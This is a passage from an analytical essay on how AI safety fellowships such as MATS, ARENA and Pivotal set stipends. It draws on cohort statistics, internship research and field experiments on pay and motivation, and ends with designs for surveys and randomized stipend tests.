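ARENA's 2026 cohort had 26 participants, seven of them women, compared with ten women out of 29 in the previous cohort. The 2026 participants came from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. Eight were doctoral students and eight already worked in AI safety or were on a fellowship, but only one was working as a software engineer. Earlier cohorts had more mid-career engineers. The lack of a stipend probably doesn't explain the decline, because ARENA has attracted engineers on similar terms before,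 though employees who take part may lose five weeks' wages.

#### People who turn down a place

According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 108 of the 126 people offered a place in Summer 2026 accepted, so 14 percent did not. ARENA selected 35 people, and eight of them (23 percent) could not attend because of what it called personal circumstances. The difference is in the direction one would expect if pay mattered, but only 26 people across both programs did not take up their places, and neither program says how many of them had money problems.

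Some people turn down programs for reasons unrelated to pay. Yeedrag had offers from Astra and ERA and withdrew from LASR Labs before the final interview. Astra pays more than the other two, but yeedrag cited wanting to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley as the reason for choosing it.

#### What programs don't publish

The MATS analysis covers gender, race, education and whether applicants are students, and ARENA describes its participants' occupations and countries. Neither reports family income or caring responsibilities. There seems to be no public breakdown by income or caring responsibilities for SPAR, ERA or Pivotal. AI Safety Camp publishes statistics on its past editions, and its stipend requests are a rough record of who says they need money.

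This gap is serious because family income and caring duties are the characteristics most likely to determine whether a person can accept low pay. A program could have participants from 30 countries, with equal numbers of men and women, and still take nearly all of them from families that can cover a few months' rent.

### Evidence from internships and science fellowships

Research on internships suggests what the missing data might show. The Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, surveyed recent graduates for *Unpaid and Underpaid Internships* (2025). It found that 55 percent of those from middle-class families had done an internship, compared with 36 percent of those from working-class families. The gap had widened since 2018. About 61 percent of the internships paid nothing or less than the minimum wage.

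Pay explains only part of that gap. Middle-class graduates are also more likely to have useful contacts and to have attended universities where employers recruit. The survey shows that access is unequal in a market where low pay is common, but it can't show how much more equal access would be if every internship paid a living wage.

In a 2022 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, graduating seniors in the United States who had done a paid internship averaged 1.61 job offers, compared with 0.94 for those who had done an unpaid one and 0.77 for those with no internship. The gap between paid and unpaid interns is probably not due to pay alone, because employers probably choose stronger candidates for paid posts and paid internships are more common in fields with plenty of jobs.

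For *College Major, Internship Experience, and Employment Opportunities* (2016), Nunley, Pugh and colleagues sent employers more than 9,000 fictitious résumés and randomly listed an internship on some of them. Listing one raised the rate of interview requests by about 14 percent, an advantage lost to people who can't afford to take an internship. However, the researchers did not vary whether the internship was paid, and they studied business jobs rather than research jobs.

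These findings apply best to AI safety programs without stipends, such as SPAR and ARENA, and less to MATS or Pivotal, which pay well above the minimum wage. Interns are also mostly students or recent graduates who may depend on their parents, while a 27-year-old fellow is more likely to depend on savings or a partner. Low pay probably favors people with other financial support in AI safety programs too, but the size of the British gap does not carry over.

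Working conditions may matter as much as pay. The Royal Society (2025), Britain's national academy of sciences, compared applicants to two of its early-career fellowships with the researchers eligible for them. Women were 42 percent of the eligible researchers but only 27 percent of applicants to the standard fellowship. They were 75 percent of applicants to the Dorothy Hodgkin Fellowship, which has a reputation for flexibility.

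The comparison overstates the effect of flexibility. The full Royal Society report explains that the Dorothy Hodgkin scheme is specifically for scientists who need a flexible working pattern because of their personal circumstances. Some of the women who chose it would presumably have applied for the standard fellowship if that were the only option, so part of the difference comes from women choosing one scheme over the other. But a 48-point gap is still large, and it suggests that a program with few parents among its applicants should look at its hours and location before raising everyone's stipend.

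### Making places easier to take up

Full cost coverage helps people without savings most. MATS advertises the same stipend for Winter and Summer 2027, plus housing, food and travel, so a single person has few financial reasons to decline. The package is less help to someone with a mortgage or children at home.

On-request stipends cost less and can reach the same people, provided the organizer advertises them before the deadline, because someone who assumes a program is unpaid won't apply. The savings may be small, though. Ellen's estimate for the 2025 AI Safety Camp allowed for up to about 130 stipends for some 150 people, so a yes-or-no question about stipends may not exclude many.

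#### More for senior fellows

Pivotal's *Applications Open* advertised a stipend of £5,000 for nine weeks in 2025. The program now pays £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows. Someone earning £60,000 a year gives up about £10,400 in salary over nine weeks, so the senior rate reduces their loss from about £4,400 to £2,400. If five of 25 fellows qualify, the higher rate costs Pivotal an extra £10,000, compared with £50,000 if everyone received it.

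A senior rate is a sensible way to recruit people with good jobs, but it doesn't target financial need, since it pays a 40-year-old engineer with savings more than a 24-year-old who supports a parent. It may also cause resentment between fellows who do the same work on the same team for different pay. Organizers can limit this resentment by publishing the criteria for the senior rate and tying them to years of relevant experience, so that nobody has to negotiate or disclose a salary.

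#### Help for parents and carers

A separate childcare allowance suits parents better than a higher stipend for everyone. If five of 120 fellows each needed $2,500 a month for childcare during a three-month program, the allowance would cost $37,500, about 7 percent of what MATS's latest raise costs for a cohort of that size. More parents would probably join once the program advertised the allowance, which is the reason to offer it. A cap per fellow would keep the budget predictable.

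Money can't solve every problem for this group. A parent who shares custody may be unable to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, even with a bigger stipend or a family apartment.

#### Remote places

Remote participation helps people who can't move because of children, a partner's job or a visa, and it saves the program the cost of a room. In Winter 2023–24, five of the 63 MATS fellows took part entirely remotely. For Winter 2027, MATS prefers in-person attendance but will consider remote participation case by case for "exceptional candidates."

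Reserving remote places for exceptional applicants limits whom they help, because a parent who is as good as the typical fellow would still have to move or decline. Organizers who want remote places to widen access should offer them based on circumstances to any applicant who meets the normal standard, and say so in the call for applications.

Remote fellows miss a lot of contact with other people in the field. ARENA's participants rated the value of working at its London office, which it shares with other AI safety groups, at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. One or two funded weeks on site would give remote fellows some of that contact.

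#### Unpaid hours before an offer

Applying also takes time. One applicant, Yeedrag, spent about 60 hours on seven applications, including 22 on MATS, which rejected him, about 17 on Astra, and three and a half on ERA. A student can fit this into a vacation more easily than a nurse on shifts or a parent with a full-time job can, and a stipend doesn't help people who give up while applying.

Organizers can help by keeping the first stage short and saving long tests for applicants with a real chance. They could also pay applicants to take those tests. In Summer 2026, MATS invited 519 applicants to a work test or interview. Paying each of them $40 an hour for three hours would have cost about $62,000, less than the cost of two fellows.

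## Whether high pay attracts people who do not care about the goal

A higher stipend may also attract people who join mainly for pay or career and would leave safety work for a better offer. Critics call them mercenary participants. They take places from other applicants, and some may later use their training to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

### The argument against generous pay

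A writer using the name CitizenTen made this argument in an April 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post called "The Vultures Are Circling." Funding for young people interested in AI risk and similar causes was growing quickly. CitizenTen described people telling each other online to fake interest in a cause to get a grant, and had heard of chat groups about how to game the application process. CitizenTen predicted that as rewards rose, more applicants would imitate what funders wanted to see, and that even good interviewers would let more of them through.

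The post's evidence was thin, and when readers asked about it, CitizenTen said it came from hearsay and anecdotes and that the behavior was not yet common. One of the post's main examples was a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions. By contrast, someone who fakes interest to get into MATS still has to do 12 weeks of research under a mentor, which is a lot of effort for $19,200 unless they want the training anyway.

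Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, calls selecting and cultivating motivation "by far the best steering tool" that a training program has, because the program can't control which jobs its alumni take, and many of the best-paid jobs for people with their skills involve building more capable AI. An interviewer looking for liars would miss the applicants he is concerned about, who may honestly enjoy safety research and still take the highest offer afterward.

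Another forum user said that €3,000 a month was far too much for beginners whose impact was uncertain. This objection is about value for money, and it would apply even if every fellow were devoted to the cause. Others replied that the stipend was below the minimum wage in Geneva and that people with machine learning skills could earn much more elsewhere. It comes to €692 a week, less than most full-time AI safety programs now pay.

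### The argument for paying well

Some people with excellent job prospects care a great deal about AI risk, and a program that pays too little can lose them as well as the people who mainly want the money. Good pay can also make a program look serious, as one MATS alumnus pointed out.

People who only want money also have better options in AI. MATS's Winter 2027 stipend is less than a quarter of what a junior engineer could earn at a leading AI company over the same period.

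That reasoning only covers people who already have such an offer. A graduate who wants one may see a fellowship as a way to get it, and might accept a low stipend for the same reason that students pay for degrees. Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar point in 2023. A commenter had argued that the program's precautions were outdated because everyone already knew that AI was the best field for money or status. Kidd replied that MATS gave people fairly easy access to mentors at the leading AI companies, which could attract applicants with no interest in reducing risk.

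### What a mercenary participant costs

Kidd warned that if a program accepts someone who does not care about the goal, it might speed up that person's contribution to AI capabilities, and that person might displace someone who cared about the risk.

MATS roughly estimated the first harm in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It judged that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety research would be worthwhile even if it also meant adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. Even at the lower ratio, a cohort would do more good than harm if four-fifths of its members went into capabilities work.

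MATS's estimate is probably too generous. It is based partly on the view that most capabilities researchers work on things that have little effect on the risk, such as image generation. Critics worry more about alumni who help a leading company train its next model, each of whom could do far more harm than a typical capabilities researcher. But MATS thought most of its fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway, so it isn't responsible for everything they do later.

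If other costs have not changed, each additional MATS fellow in Winter 2027 costs about $45,000. A fellow who leaves the field has used that money and a place that could have gone to the next candidate.

### How motivated MATS fellows have been

MATS asked its Winter 2023–24 mentors to rate how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk. The median score was 8 out of 10, and 85 percent of fellows scored 6 or more. A score of 5 meant a fellow was partly motivated by the goal but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient, so by this measure about 15 percent of the cohort were mercenary or close to it.

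When Kidd cited these scores, a critic objected that many of the mentors worked at or closely with large AI companies. The critic worried that fellows wanted company jobs for the prestige, and that mentors who had chosen those jobs themselves might not be good judges of that motive.

Kidd replied that 63 percent of the fellows who scored 5 or below had a mentor at a large AI company, compared with 27 percent of the rest. Company mentors gave an average score of 7.3 and rated 78 percent of their fellows at 6 or above. Other mentors averaged 8.0 and rated 90 percent that highly. Kidd thought company mentors were stricter, had less committed fellows, or probably both. The critic thought it much more likely that their fellows were less committed.

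The breakdown shows that company mentors did not give everyone high scores. It doesn't show whether the low scores reflect strict mentors or less committed fellows, because that would require people outside each team to rate the same fellows. The numbers are also small. In a cohort of 63, the percentages imply that about eight fellows scored 5 or below and that five of them had company mentors. If one of those five had worked with someone else, the share of low scorers with company mentors would have been 50 percent instead of 63 percent.

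Kidd also reported that 3.7 percent of surveyed alumni were working on AI capabilities. One of them had joined a company's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. The 3.7 percent figure is low, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey, and people disagree about which jobs count as safety work.

These results are weak evidence of how pay affects who applies, because they cover one cohort at one rate, $30 an hour. To measure the effect, MATS would need comparable ratings from a cohort on a different stipend, and even then other changes in the program could explain a difference.

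#### An account of two cohorts

Simon Lermen attended MATS in Summer 2023, when it paid $40 an hour, and again in Summer 2025, when it paid $30. In 2025 Lermen wrote that few people in either cohort were preoccupied with existential risk from AI, the danger that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Lermen guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly, with fewer very impressive people in the second cohort but also fewer very weak ones.

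The second cohort earned a quarter less per hour than the first, but Lermen didn't report that it seemed more committed. It should have seemed so if high stipends were the main attraction for uncommitted people. This suggests that the stipend was not the main influence on motivation, though it is one person's impression, and MATS became much better known between the two cohorts.

A change in what mentors look for may matter more than pay. Habryka has claimed that half of MATS fellows can't explain at the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. Lermen called this "somewhat true" but thought that most fellows were very concerned about the risk. Kidd rejected the claim but agreed that mentors increasingly select for the ability to do research rather than for knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd considers this a strength of the program. If mentors choose fellows for their coding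 skills, a cohort can become less mission-driven regardless of the stipend.

### Three field experiments

No experiment seems to have randomly varied the stipend of an AI safety fellowship, but economists have run similar experiments on recruitment for public-service jobs.

#### Mexico

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a government program hiring 350 community development agents for some of Mexico's poorest municipalities. Recruiters advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month at randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at the rest. The 2,254 applicants at the 106 sites took an exam that measured reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

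The better-paid sites attracted 26 percent more applicants, though the difference could be due to chance. Their applicants had earned about 820 pesos more a month in previous jobs and did better on the reasoning test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The higher wage raised the share of job offers accepted from 43 to 58 percent.

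The difference in motivation is tiny, so the safest conclusion is that higher pay did no harm. The motivation scores came from applicants' own answers during a job application. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that applicants had distorted their answers, but they did not track how the recruits performed.

#### Uganda

Deserranno (2019) found the opposite in *Financial Incentives as Signals*. BRAC, a large nongovernmental organization, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice and sell goods such as soap and pain relievers. Promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could advertise different figures. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes three leaflets, each shown in a different set of villages. The leaflets advertised monthly earnings of at least 7,000 Ugandan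 shillings (about $2), up to 30,000 ($9) or up to 200,000 ($59).

Some women only answered questions about the job. In the comparison group, 40.3 percent thought the job put earning money and other private goals ahead of helping the community. The share was 6.9 percentage points higher among women who had seen the highest pay figure.

Among another 4,863 women who had the chance to apply, higher advertised pay attracted 36 percent more applicants, according to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, but women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply. Recruits who had seen the highest advertised pay were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and they carried out fewer of the checks on pregnant women and new mothers that were a key part of the job.

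#### Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied advertised career prospects rather than pay. Zambia's government was creating a new community health job. Recruiters used posters about serving the community in half of 48 districts, and posters about gaining skills and moving into more senior medical jobs in the other half. Neither poster mentioned pay. All recruits later received the same wage and the same information about promotion, so any difference in their work should reflect the kind of people each poster attracted.

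The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants scored 2.34 on a measure of attachment to their community, compared with 2.51 in the other districts, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap appeared only among weaker applicants. Hiring panels strongly favored good exam results, and the people they chose averaged 2.55 on community attachment in both groups. Picking applicants at random would typically have produced averages of 2.46 and 2.54.

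Recruits from districts that advertised the job as a career made 29 percent more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in their areas. Advertising a career therefore produced better health workers, at least when selection panels could identify the strongest applicants.

### Why the results differ

A person joins a program if s + v ≥ w, where v includes mission motivation and everything else of value except the stipend. Raising the stipend attracts people who were just short of joining. Some of them care only mildly about the mission and have ordinary job prospects, while others care a great deal but have excellent prospects.

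The effect of higher pay on average motivation depends on how many motivated and unmotivated applicants it attracts. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, higher pay lowers average motivation if motivation is unrelated to outside options. It raises average motivation if more motivated people also have better outside options, and outside options rise more steeply than motivation from one person to the next. The results from Mexico fit the second case.

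In Uganda, higher pay also seems to have lowered v. The women knew little about the job, so they inferred what it involved from the pay, and some who wanted to help their community concluded that it was mostly about selling. The highest figure there was also nearly 29 times the lowest, whereas in Mexico the higher wage was only a third above the lower one, close to MATS's recent 28 percent stipend increase.

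The higher dropout rate in Uganda may not be due entirely to weak motivation. Women who had read "up to 200,000 shillings" probably expected more than most promoters earned, and Ashraf and colleagues attribute the 14-point difference to disappointment about pay. A fellowship that pays a fixed, advertised stipend wouldn't disappoint people in this way.

### Which case a fellowship resembles

Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere under three conditions, which AI safety programs meet to different degrees.

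The job's social purpose has to be common knowledge. Applicants to an established program such as MATS can read its research and talk to alumni, so they don't need to infer its purpose from the stipend. A new program with a high stipend and a vague description is closer to the Ugandan case.

Recruiters must also be able to identify the ablest applicants. MATS uses work tests and interviews and makes offers to about one applicant in 18, so it probably identifies them better than the Zambian panels did.

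The last condition is that talent must raise pay more outside the job than in it. Very able people then have a financial reason to stay away, and those who apply anyway must care about the work. MATS meets this condition if only the stipend counts, because it pays brilliant and average fellows the same, while technology companies pay brilliant people more. But a fellowship can also lead to a highly paid job, and the most able fellows have the best chance of getting one. If that prospect is valuable enough, able people will apply whether or not they care about AI risk.

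Company fellowships are the most likely to attract people who do not care about the goal. Anthropic pays its fellows an experienced engineer's salary and hires many of them afterward, so a talented engineer has good reasons to apply even without any concern about AI risk. The Zambian result is therefore most reassuring for nonprofits with moderate stipends, a clear mission and careful selection.

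### How far selection can correct the pool

Suppose that 80 percent of a program's applicants are motivated by its mission, and that a raise lowers this to 60 percent. If the selection process passes 90 percent of motivated applicants and 30 percent of the others, the motivated share of those who pass falls from about 92 percent to about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a good selection process can reduce the effect of a less motivated applicant pool without eliminating it.

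Before the raise, 72 of every 100 applicants are motivated and pass, and six others also pass, so 92 percent of those who pass are motivated. After the raise, 54 motivated applicants and 12 others pass, and the share falls to 82 percent. In general,

motivated share of those who pass = ma / (ma + (1 − m)b)

where m is the motivated share of applicants, a is the share of motivated applicants who pass, and b is the share of other applicants who pass.

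Selection halves the drop in the share of motivated people, from 20 percentage points among applicants to about 10 among fellows, but a cohort of 120 would still have 98 motivated fellows instead of 111. To bring the motivated share of the cohort back to 92 percent, the program would have to accept only about 11 percent of unmotivated applicants while still accepting 90 percent of motivated ones. An application form and one or two interviews probably could not do this.

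The raise might still be worthwhile. Even if unmotivated fellows contributed nothing, a 13 percent increase in the average productivity of motivated fellows would let the program break even. The raise could produce that increase by attracting several experienced researchers who would otherwise have stayed in industry.

The reason the motivated share fell also matters. If a raise adds unmotivated applicants while everyone else still applies, the program has as many good candidates as before and only needs a better way to identify them. If the raise puts motivated people off, as it did with some health volunteers in Uganda, better interviews cannot bring them back because they never apply.

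### The stipend and the career it leads to

The career that follows a fellowship can be worth much more than the stipend. Suppose a fellowship raises a graduate's chance of getting a job paying $350,000 a year from 5 to 15 percent, and the graduate would otherwise earn $150,000. The higher chance adds $40,000 in expected pay over the first two years, which is more than twice MATS's Winter 2027 stipend and nearly ten times its latest increase.

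Cutting the stipend by a quarter would do little to deter this graduate, but it could well deter someone who cares more about AI risk and has to pay rent at home. Low pay is a poor way to keep out people who don't care about the goal if they come mainly to advance their careers.

Before a career fair for the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked fellows which organizations interested them, and the top choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd attributed this mainly to research topics. About 44 percent of the cohort worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and large AI companies have some of the leading teams in that field. Kidd also accepted that money and status probably motivated some fellows.

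Participants who want to work at an AI company may still care about safety. Kidd considers it generally good for fellows to join the companies' safety teams, and some research requires access to their most advanced models. A better test of commitment is whether a person would turn down a higher-paid capabilities job to stay in safety.

A program that wants fewer of its fellows to pursue company careers can do more through its choice of mentors than through its stipend. One critic urged MATS to add many more mentors in AI governance, as ERA had done when it planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance. Kidd replied that MATS had approached 25 researchers in governance and related fields but that few were available. The pay fellows can expect from later employers also matters. Kidd suspected that people choosing between equally useful jobs often took the one with better pay and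 conditions, which favors the companies over government and policy work.

### Ways to select for motivation

MATS has used low pay as a filter. In 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* listed stipends well below industry internship pay among the barriers that made MATS less attractive than comparable industry programs. The low stipends may have discouraged people who were choosing between the two based on pay, but they also filtered out people without savings. Other methods select for motivation more directly.

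#### Applications and tests

At the time, MATS also required applicants to answer difficult questions about AI safety and to have the background knowledge an introductory course provides. Someone with only a passing interest may not want to make that effort. The questions are a weaker filter now that applicants can ask a language model to write their answers.

Lermen suggested a short test without internet access or AI assistance. Applicants would explain, for example, why a system trained by trial and error might start to seek power. One commenter thought people could easily game such questions. The questions also measure knowledge rather than motivation, but a candidate who can discuss the arguments in a live conversation has at least spent time on them.

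Interviewers should judge candidates by their reasoning rather than their conclusions. A candidate who knows the case for extreme risk and gives good reasons to doubt part of it may be more committed than one who has memorized the expected answer. CitizenTen also opposed purity tests, arguing that requiring agreement with a consensus would harm a community that values clear thinking.

#### Advertising and past behavior

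In its early years, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and on AI safety forums and job boards. This attracted people who already cared about the subject but missed outsiders who might have come to care about it. By Summer 2023, MATS was also advertising on Twitter and on a popular AI safety YouTube channel.

A clear statement of purpose is a filter with fewer drawbacks, and it doesn't limit who sees the advertisement. Lermen wanted the MATS website to say plainly that AI could kill everyone and that the program exists to prevent that. BRAC made a similar change after the Ugandan experiment and now emphasizes volunteering more and earnings less. AI safety programs shouldn't hide the stipend, since people who need it have to know about it before they apply, but they can describe the mission first.

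Past behavior is probably better evidence of commitment than stated beliefs. In Uganda, high advertised pay put off women who had already volunteered in health care. An AI safety applicant might have finished an unpaid project, organized a reading group or turned down a better-paid job. Organizers should consider how much free time each applicant had, or they may mistake wealth for commitment. A nurse with two children who gives three evenings a month may be as motivated as a student who gives a full summer while their parents pay the rent.

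#### Judging fellows during the program

Organizers learn much more about fellows once the program starts. MATS has required fellows to write a research plan after the first month, explaining which danger their project addressed and how the work would reduce it. Writing such a plan can also strengthen fellows' motivation, because it makes them think about why the project matters.

The extension is a natural point for a second selection decision, since a mentor has by then worked with the fellow for weeks. MATS currently grants extensions to most fellows who apply. If MATS wanted to use them to select for motivation, it should also ask someone other than the mentor, because the mentor may mainly want help finishing a project.

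### Does useful work require mission motivation?

Some people in the field think motivation matters less than Habryka believes. In a discussion of Lermen's post, one commenter argued that someone indifferent to existential risk can still build good tools for safety researchers, out of curiosity or pride in the work. The commenter added that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mostly need skilled people.

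Habryka replied that people who want interesting work or money can usually find more of both by building powerful AI. That is often true, but people also choose jobs for their colleagues, location or hours. A good engineer who likes the team may stay in safety work for years without strong views about AI risk.

Motivation probably matters less during a fellowship than after it. Fellows usually work on mentor-approved topics under regular supervision, so an indifferent but skilled fellow can produce a useful paper. Later they may choose their own topics and employers, and skill alone won't lead them to the problems that matter most for safety. A program that mainly supplies engineers to existing teams can therefore put less weight on motivation than one that aims to train future research leaders.

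The field experiments suggest that social motivation helps, as do academic ability and career ambition. In Uganda, more socially motivated workers did better and stayed longer. In Zambia, two groups of recruits were equally attached to their communities, but the group with better exam results and more career ambition achieved more.

Motives other than concern about AI risk are also worth looking for. One MATS mentor preferred people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and thought that concern about risk was only sometimes a sign of this. The mentor also noted that fellows benefit most from projects with clear, quick results, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. Career pressure can therefore push even strongly motivated fellows toward shallow projects.

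Habryka's opponent in that discussion still supported testing applicants' values, and thought MATS had so many applicants that it could choose highly motivated people without losing much technical skill. MATS has less choice than the number of applications suggests, because mentors found only 189 people acceptable in Summer 2026. But if 15 percent of those people were as weakly committed as the lowest-rated fellows of Winter 2023–24, MATS could have rejected them and still had about 160 candidates for its 126 offers, provided enough of the rest suited the mentors who had places.

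## How to check whether the pay is right

Careful selection achieves little if the best candidates turn down their places. An organizer can check whether a stipend is right by counting those refusals, watching for signs that participants are short of money during the program, and choosing carefully whom to ask about pay and what to ask them. A large program, or several small ones together, can also run an experiment.

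### Declined offers

The share of people who accept a place is the easiest number to collect. Few AI safety programs publish it.

| Round | Places offered | Not taken up | Share | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, September 2025 | 31 | 4 | 13% | Three deferrals, one outside job |
| ARENA, January 2026 | 34 | 9 | 26% | Personal circumstances |
| ARENA, early summer 2026 | 35 | 8 | 23% | Personal circumstances |
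| MATS, Summer 2026 | 126 | 18 | 14% | None |

The share of offers refused at ARENA doubled between September and January, although the package had slightly improved, with participants housed in a single block near the office instead of scattered Airbnb rentals. In groups this small, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five, so an organizer shouldn't change the stipend because of one bad round.

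The reasons people refuse a place are more useful than the refusal rate. Three of the four people who did not come in September asked ARENA for a place in the next round, so they still wanted to attend. "Personal circumstances" could mean an ill parent, a visa problem or five weeks without wages, and only the last has much to do with pay. Short notice can also keep good people away, and a stipend does not fix that. ARENA once started a round two months after announcing it, and thought this had probably lost it strong candidates.

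Organizers should also record how highly mentors ranked each person who declined. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 63 people on the waitlist for Summer 2026, more than enough to fill 18 places. Refusals from the bottom of mentors' lists would therefore do MATS little harm, but even a few from the top could justify a raise.

### Signs of trouble during and after the program

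Organizers can find out how many hours of outside paid work fellows do by asking them anonymously in the third week. If a fellow works evening shifts to cover rent, the stipend is less than that fellow needs. But an engineer who keeps one client may only want a job to return to, so the organizer should also ask what would happen if the fellow stopped the outside work.

If hourly pay is too low, people may work fewer hours than planned. The Dovetail fellowship, a small program in a mathematical branch of AI safety called agent foundations, paid four fellows $25 an hour and let them choose their hours. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, they worked about 1,000 hours in total, fewer than the organizer had budgeted for. The pay may have been too low to compete with their other commitments, but people with flexible hours often work less than they intend, whatever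 the pay.

Dropouts are a late and insensitive sign that pay is too low. None of the 36 fellows in the 2024 extension of MATS left early, but with a group that small, the underlying dropout rate could still be as high as 8 percent. Fellows also generally had to secure a grant before joining, so people who couldn't get funding never had the chance to drop out.

If fellows ask for advances before they arrive, the problem is usually the payment schedule. If they are still asking in the second month, the stipend is probably too low. A program that never mentions advances may receive no requests even when fellows are borrowing from friends.

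Alumni who leave safety work are the weakest evidence of whether the stipend is right, because many leave for lack of a job. Five months after the 2024 extension, three of the 18 fellows who answered a follow-up had no paid position, which MATS attributed partly to a shortage of safety jobs. A larger stipend might have given them longer to search, but it would not have created more jobs. Alumni who turned down a safety job for a better-paid one elsewhere are more relevant, although their choice reflects salaries in the field more than the stipend.

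Low response rates make career surveys hard to interpret. In a 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 respondents worked on AI capabilities, but only 46 percent of alumni responded, leaving about 85 unaccounted for. The true share of alumni working on capabilities could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 55 percent, although the upper end would require all 85 to work on capabilities. According to the analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS treats those results as an upper bound on its impact. Looking up the missing alumni on public professional profiles would take little effort and narrow the range.

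### What programs have reported about changes in pay

No program appears to have published its acceptance rates from before and after a stipend change, or how many people declined because of money. Several had the chance, since Anthropic and MATS both announced large raises in 2026 and Pivotal paid 20 percent more that year than in 2025.

LASR Labs may have raised its stipend too. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, advertised £11,000 for 13 weeks, and LASR Labs offered the same amount for July to October 2026. The £15,000 on cleverhack's map is 36 percent higher, so either LASR Labs has announced a raise for a later round or the map is wrong. At £11,000, the weekly rate would be £846 instead of £1,154.

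ARENA's move from Airbnbs to better, slightly more expensive housing is the closest thing to a reported test. Participants were very positive about the new accommodation, but their average rating of ARENA's operations rose only from 9.6 to 9.7 out of 10 because it was already near the maximum. The rating also excludes people who had turned down a place.

MATS will soon be able to make a rough comparison of acceptance rates at two pay levels. About 86 percent of people accepted its Summer 2026 offers, which paid $31.25 an hour, and its Winter 2027 offers pay $40. With about 126 offers again, MATS has a good chance of detecting an improvement only if acceptance reaches about 96 percent. Even then, the season might explain the change. Differences in outcomes between cohorts also partly reflect differences in who applies, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

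### Whom to ask

An alumni survey like the one MATS used in 2023 leaves out everyone who didn't attend because the stipend was too low. It can support a cut, but it can rarely show that a program needs to raise its stipend. At most, many alumni reporting minimums just below the current stipend would hint that other people's minimums are just above it.

An organizer should also ask three other groups:

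- **Applicants.** A short, separate form after the application can ask about money. Selectors should not see the answers, and the form should say so.
- **People who declined a place.** There are usually few enough to telephone. MATS had 18 in Summer 2026, and calls of 15 minutes each would have taken less than a day.
- **People who started the application but did not finish it.** The organizer can contact them only if the first page asks for an email address and permission to follow up.

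The last group may be large, since about 850 people seem to have started an application for MATS's Summer 2025 program without completing every stage. Emailing all of them might bring 85 replies, mostly from people with strong feelings. A better approach would be to pick 100 at random, offer each a small payment and send two reminders. If 60 of them replied, their answers would represent the group better than the 85 from the mass email.

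People who never opened the application form are harder to find, but organizers could ask participants in unpaid programs or members of university AI safety groups whether they considered applying and what discouraged them.

### Questions that do not push the answer

"What is the smallest stipend you would accept?" invites a low answer from an applicant who wants to look committed, and a high one from somebody who thinks the reply will set their pay. "Would a larger stipend have helped?" is worse, because almost anyone would say yes. Questions about facts and specific offers are safer. A nine-week program in London could ask applicants:

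1. If you do not join this program, what will you most likely do in those nine weeks, and what will you earn before tax?
2. Which bills at home would you still have to pay during the program, and how much are they per month?
3. Suppose the program offered you £[amount] for the nine weeks, plus £2,000 toward housing. Would you accept, decline or be unsure?

The form shows each person one amount, chosen at random from, say, £4,000, £6,000, £8,000 and £10,000. People don't have to name a figure themselves, and they don't see a range of options that might suggest a normal answer. The share who would accept each amount shows how many people that stipend would satisfy. With 400 replies, or 100 per amount, each share would have a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points.

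People who declined a place need different questions:

1. What led you to decline?
2. Would a change to any one of these have led you to accept: dates, notice, location, visa, family arrangements, project, mentor, stipend, or none of them?

The open question should come before the list, so that the list doesn't prompt people to mention money, and the form should shuffle the list's items. The program could ask people who abandoned the application "Why did you stop?" and "What stipend, if any, did you expect?" The second question identifies those who left because they wrongly believed the program was unpaid.

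People tend to overstate how likely they are to accept a hypothetical offer. An organizer can check for this by comparing how many selected applicants say they would accept the current stipend with how many actually do. If 95 percent say they would and 86 percent do, the percentages for other stipend amounts are probably several points too high as well.

### Varying the advertised stipend

An organizer can test pay with an experiment instead of relying on what people say. Suppose a program pays £6,000 and is considering £8,000. The organizer lists 40 places to advertise, such as university mailing lists, and pairs similar ones. For each pair, the organizer tosses a coin to decide which place gets an advertisement for "at least £8,000" and which gets one for "at least £6,000." Separate links show where each application came from. To pay fellows equally for the same work, the program then gives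 everyone £8,000 and says so when it makes offers.

A program has to choose at random which pay figure appears in each channel, because channels attract different people. Dovetail's applicants fell into two groups, those already involved in its research community and those applying to anything vaguely related to AI. The organizer suspected that the second group came from a couple of large Slack workspaces. If those workspaces had shown a higher figure than the other channels, high pay would have seemed to attract uncommitted applicants, even if it had no effect.

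Two or three channels are not enough, since applicants from one mailing list also resemble each other. The number of applicants the experiment needs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of applicants per channel and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 applicants per channel and a ρ of 0.05, the experiment needs nearly twice as many people as one that assigns each person separately.

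#### What it can separate

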